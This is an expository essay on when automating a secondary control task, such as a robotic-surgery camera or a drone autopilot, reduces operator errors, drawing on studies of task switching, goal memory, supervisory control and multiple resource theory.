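# Automating a secondary control task in human supervision of an AI system: when it reduces errors

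## What it means to automate a secondary control task

A person who runs a complicated machine often has two things to control at once, and sometimes the machine can take over one of them. In robotic surgery, for example, the surgeon sits at a console and uses a pair of hand controls to move instruments held by robot arms inside the patient. The same controls also move the camera, but they can't do both at once. To change the view, the surgeon presses a foot pedal, which freezes the instruments and connects the hand controls to the camera, then releases the pedal to control the instruments again. Kossowsky and Nisky (2021), in *Predicting the Timing of Camera Movements From the Kinematics of Instruments*, note that surgeons, especially experts, move the camera frequently, so these interruptions are common. Moving the camera less often isn't a good solution, because studies reviewed in the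 paper link poor views to surgical errors and injuries.

Automating the camera removes most of the pedal presses and the pauses they cause, when the instruments sit idle. But it also creates new work, because the surgeon now has to monitor the camera. If the camera follows the wrong instrument or swings away in the middle of a stitch, the surgeon has to notice, take back control, fix the view and decide when to let the camera move automatically again.

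So does the total number of errors fall, or only the number in the task that the machine took over? Take an invented tally. In an hour of manual work a surgeon makes six errors with the instruments and four with the camera, and the automatic camera makes only one. If the instrument errors stay at six, the total has dropped from ten to seven. If they rise to nine, because the view keeps shifting under the surgeon's hands, the total is back at ten, and a study that counted only camera errors would still report a 75 percent improvement. (The tally also treats all errors as equal, which they are not. A cut artery is worse than a badly framed picture.)

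### Operating one thing, supervising another

In this example, controlling the instruments is the primary task, meaning the one whose errors matter most to the outcome and which the person keeps. Controlling the camera is the secondary control task, which the same person must do in order to do the primary task, but which a machine might do instead. The secondary task is still essential here, because the surgeon needs to see to operate.

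A surgeon with an automatic camera is doing some supervisory control, which means directing and watching a system that acts partly on its own, and stepping in when needed. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described supervisory control as two loops. In the lower loop, a computer acts on the physical process and reads back measurements. In the upper loop, a person sets subgoals for the computer and interprets what comes back. Following Sheridan's later work, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, list five jobs for the person: plan what the machine should do, instruct it, monitor it, intervene when it goes wrong, and learn from the result. For the camera, planning might mean choosing which instrument it should follow and from how far away, and intervening means taking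 back control of it.

A surgeon who moves everything by hand has no automation to supervise. Automating the camera means the surgeon must supervise the camera while still controlling the instruments with both hands. Unlike a plant operator who watches an automatic process all day, the surgeon has to monitor the camera with whatever attention the primary task leaves over.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, noted that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace it. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who said more bluntly that automation leaves the operator either to monitor or to take over. They link this change of role to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people lose track of what the system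 is doing, rely too heavily on it when it is usually right, and grow less vigilant.

### How much the machine does, and when

Automation comes in degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting) and set out ten levels for how far the machine decides and acts by itself. The levels apply to the camera roughly as follows. At level 1 the surgeon does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one new view, and at level 5 it moves the camera there once the surgeon approves. At level 6 the surgeon has a limited time to veto the move before it happens. At level 7 the computer moves the camera and then informs the surgeon. At level 10 it moves the camera as programmed and takes no input from the surgeon.

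Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combine stages and levels into one quantity, the degree of automation. It increases when the machine takes on later stages of the task or works at a higher level within a stage. Their meta-analysis of 18 experiments relates the degree of automation to human performance, both in routine operation and when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a published exchange with Kaber, doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a reasonably complex workplace from data of this kind. Their doubt seems fair. The degree of automation is useful for describing a system but less reliable for predicting its error rate.

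Automation also differs in when the machine is in charge. Under static automation, the designer fixes the division of labour in advance. Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, blame this practice for many of the disappointing results of automation. Adaptive automation turns on or off with demand or the operator's state. Chen and colleagues describe the usual rule, in which the computer takes a task when workload is high and gives it back when workload falls. The trigger can be a model of the mission that marks certain stretches as always hard, the operator's recent error rate, or a bodily signal such as heart rate or brain activity. Under adaptable automation, the person makes the choice, as when a surgeon turns the automatic camera on with a pedal. Adaptive and adaptable automation are both meant to help when help is most useful, but they also add transfers of control, which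 static automation largely avoids as long as it works.

### Supporting tasks and unrelated ones

The phrase "secondary task" covers two different kinds of task, and driving can include both. The first is a supporting task, such as holding the speed, which a driver automates by using cruise control while steering. Speed is part of driving, bad speed control makes steering harder, and the driver can put any attention saved back into steering. A drone operator who searches for targets while software plans the route has also automated a supporting task, as has the surgeon with the camera.

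A driver who reads a phone while the car steers and brakes is in a different position from the surgeon. The car has automated a large part of the *primary* task, and the driver spends the saved attention on something that does nothing for the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to pool the research on this arrangement because the findings were mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not, and the studies also disagreed about mental workload. This research can't settle the surgeon's case, whatever it finds, because it concerns automation of the primary task.

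Experimenters often call a task "secondary" simply because they care about it less. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which the primary task was to diagnose faults and the secondary task was to answer messages. The machine helped with the diagnosis, and performance on both tasks improved. But diagnosis was the primary task, whereas the machine that controlled the surgeon's camera took over a secondary one. Anyone applying a result like this has to check which task the machine was given.

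### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of the evidence on automation and divided attention comes from a laboratory stand-in for a cockpit, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB). NASA introduced it in 1992. Its original description, *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, presents a set of tasks that resemble a flight crew's work but that people with no pilot training can do. One person faces one screen and handles four subtasks at the same time. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe them in detail:

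- System monitoring: lights change state at unpredictable moments, and the person presses the matching button before a time limit runs out. NASA's own version also has gauges that drift out of their normal range.
- Tracking: a circle wanders across a grid, and the person uses a joystick to hold it inside a central square.
- Communications: a recorded voice reads out a call sign, a radio and a frequency, and the person tunes that radio. In NASA's version some messages are for other aircraft, and the right response is to do nothing.
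- Resource management: two large fuel tanks drain constantly, and the person keeps each near 2,000 units by switching eight pumps that draw on other tanks. Pumps shut off or break down along the way, which forces a change of plan.

The scoring differs from one subtask to the next. For lights and messages the software logs whether the person responded correctly and how fast. Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues (2011), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance*, the guide to NASA's updated version, give 15 seconds as the default limit for a light. Tracking has no single moment of failure, so the software computes a root mean square deviation over each recording interval:

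RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Each d is the distance in pixels between the target and the centre at one sample, and n is the number of samples in the interval, which is 15 seconds in the guide's example. Because the distances are squared, one large deviation raises the result more than several small ones.

Missed lights, pixels of deviation and units of fuel can't be combined into a total score until someone decides how to weight them. MATB-II also records the deviation only while the person is tracking by hand. When tracking is automated, the log covers only the other three subtasks, and the experimenter has to find out separately how well the machine tracked.

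Versions of the battery also differ in what they can automate. According to Vogl and colleagues, the 1992 software could automate tracking and fuel management, while MATB-II could automate only tracking. OpenMATB, a later free version, can automate all four subtasks, but its basic form can't make the automation unreliable, so it can't be used to study how people catch automation failures. The Army laboratory's version lets the experimenter set the reliability. It has an on/off switch for each subtask's automation, can flash a light to suggest that the operator turn one on, and can force a handover that the operator can't reverse until the software allows it.

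The most important limitation here is that the four MATB subtasks compete for the same person's attention, but none of them supports another. A neglected fuel tank doesn't make the circle harder to see, whereas a badly placed camera makes the instruments harder to use. MATB experiments can therefore show what happens to attention when a machine takes over one of several tasks, but they will tend to miss errors in the primary task that come directly from the automated one.

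### Errors, time and workload

Four kinds of error come up repeatedly in research on interrupted and automated work.

1. A sequence error is resuming a procedure at the wrong step, as when a surgeon comes back from adjusting the camera and repeats or skips a stage of a suture.
2. An omission is a failure to do something the situation required. An unanswered light in the MATB is one. So is a camera fault that nobody corrects.
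3. A person can take a wrong action on the machine's advice. In the fault-diagnosis experiment by Manzey and colleagues, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis that the automated aid had produced.
4. A mode error is acting as if the system were under manual control when it is automated, or the reverse. A surgeon might move an instrument aside, expecting the view to stay still, and find that the camera has followed it. Or the surgeon might wait for a camera to follow when it is switched off.

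Mode errors are easy to make because people often fail to notice that the mode has changed. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which airline pilots detected 1 of 32 unexpected mode changes in an automated aid.

This is different from saving time or effort, and one can't be inferred from the other. *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* (Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues, 2021) found that an automatic camera made no detectable difference to total procedure time but reduced the time that instruments spent out of view. A study that measured only procedure time would have missed this improvement. Workload can mislead in the other direction. In work on drone control by Ruff and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues review, operators facing complex tasks tended to prefer a system that acted unless they overruled it. It lowered the workload they reported, but their performance got worse.

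Automation can improve performance in some circumstances and worsen it in others, even on a single measure. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people run a simulated control task with various divisions of labour between person and computer. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had relied on the computer to carry out the actions recovered less well than people who had carried them out themselves. Letting the computer choose among options lowered workload and improved people's understanding of the situation, but barely changed performance. In another experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the effect of automation depended on which task was measured. Tracking error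 was higher when pilots did all the targeting by hand than with either partial or full automation, but pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full.

### Where errors go away and where they come from

An automatic camera can remove errors by sparing the surgeon switches between camera and instruments, any of which could make the surgeon lose track of what they were doing. It can also make the primary task easier between switches, because the surgeon no longer has to plan the next view while tying a knot. But it can add errors when the camera fails and the surgeon doesn't notice, or during handovers (transfers of control between person and machine, in either direction).

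The size of these effects depends partly on trust, the operator's attitude that the automation will help reach the goal under uncertainty. Trust is distinct from reliance, the behaviour of leaving the automation in charge, but tends to increase it. A surgeon who distrusts an automated camera keeps taking back control, which brings back the task switching and adds handovers. A surgeon who lets the camera run but watches it constantly gets little relief. Too much trust leads to complacency, checking an automated task less often than its failure rate warrants. A complacent surgeon gets all of the relief but misses more failures, and may take over only after the instruments are out of sight.

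## How switching between tasks causes errors

An operator might inspect buildings through a drone's camera while also steering the drone. Each inspection follows a fixed order: zoom in, compare the image with a reference photograph, classify the building, log the result, and send it to a colleague. The operator has just classified a building when the drone drifts off its route.

To correct the drift, the operator has to set aside the goal of logging the result and recall the rules for steering. A stick movement that panned the camera a moment ago now turns the aircraft, and the operator has to watch a map instead of a photograph. After steering the drone back, the operator has to remember the suspended goal and where they were in the procedure.

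These steps cause different errors when they fail. If the operator still has the rules for inspecting in mind, they steer late or push the stick the wrong way. If the operator doesn't recall the goal, they may send a result without logging it or classify the same building twice, both of which are sequence errors. With software holding the route, the operator would not have had to switch tasks.

### The cost of loading new rules

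Psychologists use very simple tasks to measure how switching affects performance. *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (Rogers and Monsell, 1995) reports an experiment that set the pattern for later work. People saw pairs of characters such as G7 and judged either whether the letter was a vowel or whether the digit was even. The task changed on every second trial, so they always knew which one was next. They still responded more slowly and less accurately when the task changed than when it repeated. This difference is called the switch cost, and in experiments of this kind the delay is usually tenths of a second.

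When Rogers and Monsell gave people more time to prepare before each trial, the switch cost shrank, but extra time beyond roughly half a second made little further difference, and some of the cost remained after more than a second. Researchers disagree about why this residual cost persists. Rogers and Monsell thought that people can't finish setting up a task until they see something to do it on. Allport and colleagues thought that the old task's rules stay active and interfere with the new task. In support of their view, switching from a hard task to an easy, well-practised one can produce a larger switch cost than switching in the other direction. This makes sense if people have to suppress the easy task to do the hard one, but would be odd if the cost came only from setting up the new task. Both explanations could be partly right.

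A delay of a few tenths of a second will rarely matter to a drone operator. But these experiments leave out the hardest part of a real switch, which is returning to a half-finished procedure. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, argue that resuming a suspended goal is fundamentally different from changing the rules for responding. Others treat interruptions as a special case of task switching. Either way, we need an account of memory to explain why someone skips a step in a procedure they know well, because the delay measured in the laboratory is too small and too easy to prepare for.

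### How a suspended goal fades

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) treats goals as ordinary memories, which fade and compete with one another. Older theories often assumed instead that people store goals in a stack, as a computer program might. A new goal goes on top, and the one below is still intact when the new one is finished. If memory worked this way, an interruption would take time but nobody would lose their place.

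In their model every goal has an activation, and when a person asks "what was I doing?", memory returns whichever goal is most active at that moment. Activation follows the equation

m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since the goal was formed. The model allows one such retrieval every 100 milliseconds, so a person who concentrates on a new goal can raise n quickly. Once attention moves elsewhere, n stops growing while T carries on, and activation falls.

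Suppose the drone operator spends two seconds fixing the goal "log the result" in mind before turning to the steering. That gives n = 20 and T = 2 seconds, so m = ln(20 / 1.41) = 2.65. The table shows what happens to the goal after interruptions of different lengths.

| Interruption | n | T (seconds) | Activation m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20 | 2 | 2.65 |
| 3 seconds, no rehearsal | 20 | 5 | 2.19 |
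| 13 seconds, no rehearsal | 20 | 15 | 1.64 |
| 58 seconds, no rehearsal | 20 | 60 | 0.95 |
| 13 seconds, including 1 second of rehearsal | 30 | 15 | 2.05 |

Whether an activation of 1.64 is enough to retrieve the right goal depends on how active the other goals are. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the most active goal other than the right one. Suppose this level is 1.9 (an invented figure). After a 3-second interruption, the right goal is still above it and will probably come to mind. After 13 seconds, the right goal has fallen below it, and another goal, perhaps one from the previous building, is more likely to come to mind. One second of rehearsal during the longer interruption would have kept the right goal above the interference level. Activation fluctuates at random around its expected value, so a person sometimes retrieves the wrong goal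 after a short interruption or the right one after a long one.

Activation falls steeply at first and then more slowly. It drops by 0.46 in the first 3 seconds, but by only 0.69 from 13 to 58 seconds.

The example understates the operator's difficulty because it holds the interference level constant. In practice, the interruption adds goals such as "turn left" and "climb", which are newer and often more active than the suspended one. Altmann and Trafton conclude that a person needs a cue to retrieve an old goal, meaning something in view or in mind that they associate with it. The cue has to be present when the person suspends the goal, so that the association can form, and again when they return to it. It works better if it is associated with few other goals. An open log entry showing the building's number would work, but a blank screen or a generic "continue" button that looks the same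 at every step would not.

An operator can strengthen each new goal by concentrating harder before switching to it, but this helps only to a degree. Strengthening takes time, and goals often arrive every few seconds, which limits how much the operator can strengthen each one. A heavily strengthened goal also stays active after it is finished and competes with later goals.

### Losing one's place after three seconds

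*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) provides the clearest evidence on sequence errors. The researchers needed a task in which people would make enough errors to count, so they had participants repeat a cycle of seven small judgements in an order that spells the word UNRAVEL. At U, the person decides whether a character is underlined or in italics. At N, they decide whether a letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet. After L, the cycle begins again. Every display permits all seven judgements, and nothing on it shows which one comes next. Each judgement has its own pair of response keys, so the researchers could tell which step a person thought they were on, and could separate a wrong step from a wrong answer to the right step.

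The study tested 300 students. Every six steps on average, a box appeared and the student had to copy a short string of characters into it before resuming the task. For 200 of the students, the string had four characters and took 4.4 seconds on average. For the other 100, it had two and took 2.8 seconds.

| | 4.4-second interruptions | 2.8-second interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence errors, later steps (baseline) | 1.8% | 2.0% |
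| Sequence errors, first step after the interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Rise in wrong answers to the right step | none detected | none detected |

The longer interruptions tripled the rate of sequence errors and the shorter ones doubled it. This amounted to about one extra sequence error for every 25 longer interruptions and one for every 43 shorter ones. The error rate rose only on the first step after an interruption. People gave little sign of being lost. They took 3.04 seconds over that first step, compared with 2.73 for later ones, and they didn't slow down at all after the shorter interruptions.

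Interruptions made people lose their place more often, which was the only thing they had to remember during the interruption, but did not increase other errors. If interruptions had tired people or scattered their attention, people should also have got more of the judgements wrong. The difficulty of a step made little difference to how often people lost their place. They did so about equally often at N and R, although N was much harder than R, which asks only about colour.

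Decay alone does not easily explain the 2.8-second result. An ordinary step in this task also took about 2.8 seconds, so the memory of one's place had no more time to fade during an interruption than during normal work. Altmann and colleagues suggest that while a person attends to the current step, activation spreads from it to the next one in the sequence. An interruption draws attention away from the current step, which stops this spread.

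*Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance* (Altmann and Trafton, 2015), a follow-up with 150 people, developed the idea into a model of how people find their place. People first recall the step they did last, then look up what follows it in the well-learned order. If they mistakenly recall the step before last, they repeat a step. If they look up the wrong next step, they may skip one. In the paper's medical example, someone forgets to log a dose of medication, and this skipped step leads to a repeated one, a second dose.

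The same experiment added a blank second at random between steps, which improved people's placekeeping. The researchers suggest that a pause with no other work in it makes the memory of the last step more distinct. A pause is therefore harmless, or even useful, unless it comes with something to process.

These error rates probably don't carry over to real work, because the experimenters removed every external reminder of place and asked anyone who scored above 90 percent to go faster. Earlier studies, many with richer displays, mostly found the opposite pattern, in which people took longer to resume but made no more errors, perhaps because they could stop and work out where they had been. An operator with a half-filled log on the screen has a reminder that students in the UNRAVEL task lacked. But using it takes time, and a person under time pressure may not stop to look.

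### Which interruptions do most harm

Monk and colleagues tested the predicted effect of duration directly. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the screen switched to another task in which they chased a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. The researchers measured the resumption lag, the time from the recorder's return to the first click on it. In the first experiment, with 12 students, the lag averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without interruptions.

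A second experiment, with 11 usable participants, varied the interruption from 3 to 58 seconds. The average lag closely followed a logarithmic curve:

lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(interruption in seconds)

This gives a delay on return of about 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. The delay grows about as much between 3 and 13 seconds as between 13 and 58, roughly as the activation equation predicts. Errors at resumption also rose, from 2 percent after 3 seconds to 10 percent after 38 or 58. The flattening helps explain why Gillie and Broadbent found in 1989 that neither a 30-second nor a 2.75-minute interruption disrupted a computer game, and concluded that length wasn't the critical factor. Most of the effect of duration has occurred by 30 seconds, and their overall measures of performance wouldn't have detected a delay of about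 a second on return.

In the third experiment, Monk and colleagues varied how demanding the interruption was, with 12 students in each of three groups. One group saw a blank screen, another chased the aeroplane, and a third listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds. Error rates at resumption were 6 percent after the letter task and no more than 2 percent after the others. Each extra second of interruption added 39 milliseconds to the lag after the letter task, compared with 11 after the blank screen. This fits the idea that people rehearse their goal when they can and that a demanding task prevents them from doing so. Hodgetts and Jones also found, using the Tower of London puzzle, that people took longer to retrieve a goal after longer interruptions and after more complex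 ones.

The samples were small and made up of students, and the results were not fully consistent. The effect of duration was clear in the first two experiments, but in the third it was too weak to be reliable in the aeroplane group. A curve with the shape that decay would predict also doesn't prove that goals decay with time, because a longer interruption brings more competing material too. For someone deciding what to automate, the cause matters less than the pattern that a switch is more disruptive when the other task takes longer and demands more thought.

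More recent experiments have tested whether the content of the interruption matters too. In *Forgetting during interruptions*, Piątkowski, Beaman and colleagues (2024) describe experiments by Radović and Manzey (2022), who found that more complex interruptions led to more sequence errors. Whether the interruption was verbal, like the main task, or spatial made no detectable difference. Piątkowski and colleagues then tested whether errors depend on which step of the main task the interruption resembles. They built a Polish version of the UNRAVEL task around the word MILONGA and ran it online with 58 people. During each interruption, people searched for a particular letter. They made fewer sequence errors when it was the letter of the step they had just completed than when it was the letter of an unrelated step. In a second experiment, with 60 people, the interruption required them to carry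 out one of the task's seven judgements. They made the most sequence errors when the judgement came from an unrelated step, rather than from the step just completed or the one coming next.

Related interruptions did not make repeated steps rarer, which counts against the researchers' prediction that they would help people rehearse their place. Better rehearsal should have reduced repeated steps in particular. The first experiment also included letters from outside the sequence, and these were not reliably better or worse than any others, so it isn't clear whether the related letter helped or the unrelated one hurt. When the interruption involved the next step, people's errors were more often skips, as if they had already done that step. A cautious reading is that an interruption is especially confusing when it calls up another part of the same procedure. Secondary control tasks may often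 do that, because they share a display, controls and vocabulary with the primary task.

### Switching while supervising robots

All of these experiments used manual tasks. *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (Squire and Parasuraman, 2010) measured switching in people supervising automation. Participants directed a team of four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag, at a low or high level of automation. They acted faster when they repeated a kind of task than when they chose to switch to another, so the laboratory effect carried over to supervision. Switching took longer at the high level of automation. The number of robots did not affect how much time switching added.

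The result for automation suggests that a more capable machine doesn't make every part of the job easier. There are several plausible explanations, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. At a high level of automation, a single command sets off a longer chain of actions, so the operator may have more to work out before giving a different one. The operator may also have followed the robots less closely and need time to find out what they are doing. Or, if automation lets people leave a task alone for longer, their memory of their goal for it may have faded more by the time they return.

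The result for team size makes sense if changing goals impairs an operator's performance but changing robots hardly does. An operator who orders four robots in a row to defend keeps the same rules in mind throughout. Larger teams can still impair performance more, because eight robots can need attention more often than four, and the total effect depends on the number of switches as well as the effect of each. The participants also chose when to switch. They presumably picked convenient moments, so the experiment may understate the harm from an unannounced switch.

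### Alerts and checks are switches too

The operator still has to monitor an automated task. This means switching to it when the machine issues an alarm or a request for approval, or when the operator decides to check it.

An alert has most of the features that make an interruption harmful. The system determines when it appears, often leaving the person no time to finish a step or note their place, and it may require them to think about what has gone wrong. Even an alert that needs no action takes a few seconds to read and dismiss, and in the UNRAVEL task, interruptions that involved copying characters for a few seconds doubled the error rate.

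Checks are less disruptive because the operator can put them off until a step is complete. A quick glance that confirms all is well may disrupt the task very little. Its effect presumably lies between that of the blank second, which helped people keep their place, and that of the 2.8 seconds of typing, which made it harder, but none of these experiments shows where. The operator must also remember to check. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the goal model to remembering to carry out an intention later. If the model is right, the intention to look at the autopilot in a minute competes with the operator's other goals in memory and can make the operator forget their place in the inspection.

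The useful measure is therefore the change in the total number of switches. Suppose that a drone operator corrects the route by hand 30 times an hour. An autopilot takes over 26 of those corrections and leaves four, but it also raises eight false alerts, and the operator checks on it 12 times. The total is now 24 switches, only a fifth fewer, although the autopilot makes nearly nine-tenths of the corrections. Ten more false alerts would raise the total to 34, which is more than without the autopilot. These invented figures count a glance as equal to a correction, which probably understates the autopilot's benefit. If Squire and Parasuraman's result holds here, each remaining switch may also take longer than before, so a small reduction in the count might not be enough.

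### When removing switches should help most

If this account is correct, automating a secondary control task should prevent the most errors when the manual task forces frequent switches in the middle of a procedure.

How often people switch matters because each switch carries only a small risk. At one extra error per 25 or 43 interruptions, the effect of removing two switches an hour would be hard to notice, but the effect of removing a hundred would be noticeable. However, Monk found in an earlier study that people resumed faster when interruptions came more often, perhaps because they had learned to rehearse. The benefit of removing switches may therefore grow more slowly than the number removed.

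Forced switches are worse than chosen ones because people can't prepare for them. An operator who decides when to adjust the route can finish logging a building first, and then has almost nothing to remember. But a surgeon has to press the camera pedal when the needle leaves the view, and can't wait for a better moment.

How often people lose their place in a procedure depends partly on where they are in it. In the UNRAVEL task, people lost their place more often in the middle of the word than at its ends, which suggests that the end of a cycle works as a natural boundary. A continuous primary task, such as holding a moving target in a sight, has no steps to skip or repeat, but switching still causes errors in it. Monk and colleagues discarded the first second of aeroplane-chasing after every switch because people's aim was so erratic while they readjusted. In such a task, automating the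 secondary task would mostly prevent these short lapses in accuracy, and counting only skipped or repeated steps would show no benefit.

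## Whether relief from one task improves the other

A manual secondary task can interfere with the main task even when the operator is not switching between them. An operator who steers a drone by hand has to watch the map and remember where the aircraft is going while searching the camera image for targets. Software that holds the course frees this attention for the search. But the search may need a different kind of attention, or the operator may use the freed attention for something else, such as a second drone.

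### Tasks that need the same resources

People find it much easier to drive while listening to the news than while reading it. Both take attention, but reading also requires the eyes, which the driver is already using. Single channel theory, which holds that people can do only one thing at a time, has trouble explaining this difference. If the theory were right, it wouldn't matter which task the machine took over. Ten seconds of steering would take ten seconds from the search, and an autopilot would free those ten seconds. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, note that the theory does fit some very fast laboratory tasks.

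Multiple resource theory, which Wickens proposed in a version of 1980, explains this by dividing attention into several pools. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. The theory makes four distinctions:

- Perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and making a movement. A driver can turn the wheel while noticing other cars.
- Seeing draws on different resources from hearing.
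- Spatial work draws on different resources from verbal work, so a person can draw a map while explaining the directions.
- Sharp central vision draws on different resources from peripheral vision, so people can walk down a corridor while looking at a sign.

Wickens reviewed 18 studies of people doing two tasks together. In 13 of them, people did better when one task used the eyes and the other used the ears. But a sound can pull attention away from a visual task. Helleberg and Wickens found that pilots were worse at watching for traffic and holding their flight path when air traffic control instructions came by voice than when they came as text.

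Wickens's method predicts how badly two tasks will interfere by adding two quantities, total demand and conflict. Total demand is the sum of how much perceiving, thinking and moving each task requires. Conflict is the sum of the weights given to each pair of resources that the two tasks use at the same time. A weight is close to 0 if people can easily use both resources together and close to 1 if they can't.

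One example is steering a drone while searching its camera image. Wickens and colleagues scored manual steering at 1 each for perceiving, thinking and moving, and searching at 2 for perceiving, for a total demand of 5. Suppose the conflict weights are 0.8 for looking at two things, 0.6 for thinking about the route while looking for targets, and 0.3 for moving the stick while looking. These add 1.7, raising the total to 6.7. With an autopilot, the only steering left is an occasional look at the map, which scores 0.5.

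| Tasks done together | Total demand | Conflict | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steering and visual search | 5.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Autopilot and visual search | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Manual steering and listening for a message | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Autopilot and listening for a message | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

(The conflict weights and the listening task are invented. The demand scores for steering and searching are real, in the sense that the researchers assigned them by judgement before the experiment.)

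By the theory's arithmetic, automating one task can help another even if they don't both need the same scarce resource. The autopilot takes 3.4 points off the interference with visual search and 3.1 off the interference with listening, because it lowers total demand in both cases. People often summarise the theory more strictly, as predicting that automation helps only when both tasks need the same scarce resource. That stricter prediction also requires assuming that total demand does no harm until it exceeds what the person can supply. Under that assumption, someone with capacity to spare gains nothing from having more, and someone who has run out of one resource, such as looking, gains little from being spared hand movements.

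### A ground robot that drove itself

Taylor and colleagues (2013) tested the strict version. They had 60 students operate a simulated ground robot in a town, doing three tasks at once. The students drove the robot along a marked route with a joystick. They watched its video feed and clicked on enemy soldiers and armed civilians, who made up about one in thirteen of the people the robot passed. They also reported when icons appeared, disappeared or moved on a separate map.

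The map was the most difficult part. In easy stretches it showed eight icons, with about four changes a minute, and three icons changed at a time. In hard stretches it showed 24 icons, with ten changes a minute, and only one icon changed at a time. The researchers designed the driving to need little effort and the two monitoring tasks to be visually demanding.

For 29 students, the automation drove the robot. For the other 31, it played a sound whenever something changed on the map, but didn't indicate what. If the strict prediction is right, the sound should have helped much more than the automated driving, because it reduced the demand on vision.

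| | Automation off | Automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes identified, driving automation | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Map changes identified, sound alert | 43.6% | 64.0% |

Neither kind of automation detectably changed how many threats the students found in the video, and automatic driving barely improved their performance on the other remaining task.

This fits the theory, but the comparison is a little unfair to the driving automation, which could only help with the map task by freeing attention, while the alert announced each event that students were supposed to detect. The alert's effect on threat detection is a better test of whether relief from one task improves another. Although the alert relieved the right resource, it did no better than automatic driving on threat detection. Taylor and colleagues had expected it to free attention for other work, but students with the alert reported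 more effort (74 against 62 on a 100-point scale) and more time pressure. The researchers suggest that students worked harder because the sounds made them aware of changes they would otherwise have missed.

The study also compared static automation with an adaptive version that came on when the map was hard. Students with the alert identified 50 per cent of map changes when it was adaptive and 60 per cent when it was static. With automatic driving, the figures were 41 and 43 per cent. Across both groups, students found slightly more threats with adaptive automation, 75 per cent against 71. Heart rate variation, which tends to fall as workload rises, suggested that adaptive alerts lowered workload and adaptive driving raised it.

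These results are weaker evidence about adaptive automation than they seem. To imitate a system that needs time to detect a change in the operator's state, the researchers made the automation respond three minutes late. Since the demand changed every six minutes, the automation was on for six minutes of hard work and six minutes of easy work in each 24-minute run. The students had help for half as long as in the static runs, and they were no more likely to have it when the work was hard than when it was easy.

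Students whose robot drove itself also showed signs of losing interest. Their heart rate variability rose well above its resting level, and their self-reported worry didn't change. Worry usually falls once people become absorbed in a task, but Taylor and colleagues note that it tends not to fall during long, monotonous watching tasks. They conclude that automatic driving had turned the job into such a task. They may be right, but the automation was also meant to lower workload, and it is hard to tell a relieved operator from a bored one by heart rate variability. The students' threat detection didn't get worse, at least within 24 minutes.

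### Drones that flew themselves

The experiment by Wickens and colleagues gave a very different result. (Dixon, Wickens and Chang published what appears to be the same experiment in a journal in 2005.) Thirty-six student pilots, nearly all men and all with at least a private licence, flew a simulated drone on ten-leg reconnaissance missions. Each leg began with a message giving the coordinates of the next building to inspect and a question to answer about it. The pilot found the coordinates on a map and turned the drone towards them. On the way, the pilot watched the camera image for a camouflaged bunker and checked four gauges for signs of failure. After finding a bunker or reaching the building, the pilot circled it, zoomed in and reported which weapons stood on which side.

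One group of 12 did everything by hand and by eye. A second group heard the instructions, and an alarm whenever a gauge failed. The third typed in the coordinates and let an autopilot fly to them. Everyone flew one mission with a single drone and another with two.

| | By hand | Sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bunkers found, one drone | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Hidden bunkers found, two drones | 40% | 28% | 79% |
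| Gauge failures detected, one drone | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Gauge failures detected, two drones | 73% | 98% | 83% |

The autopilot raised the share of bunkers found by more than 30 percentage points, even though the search itself was not automated. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) found the same kind of benefit in an earlier experiment with a single drone.

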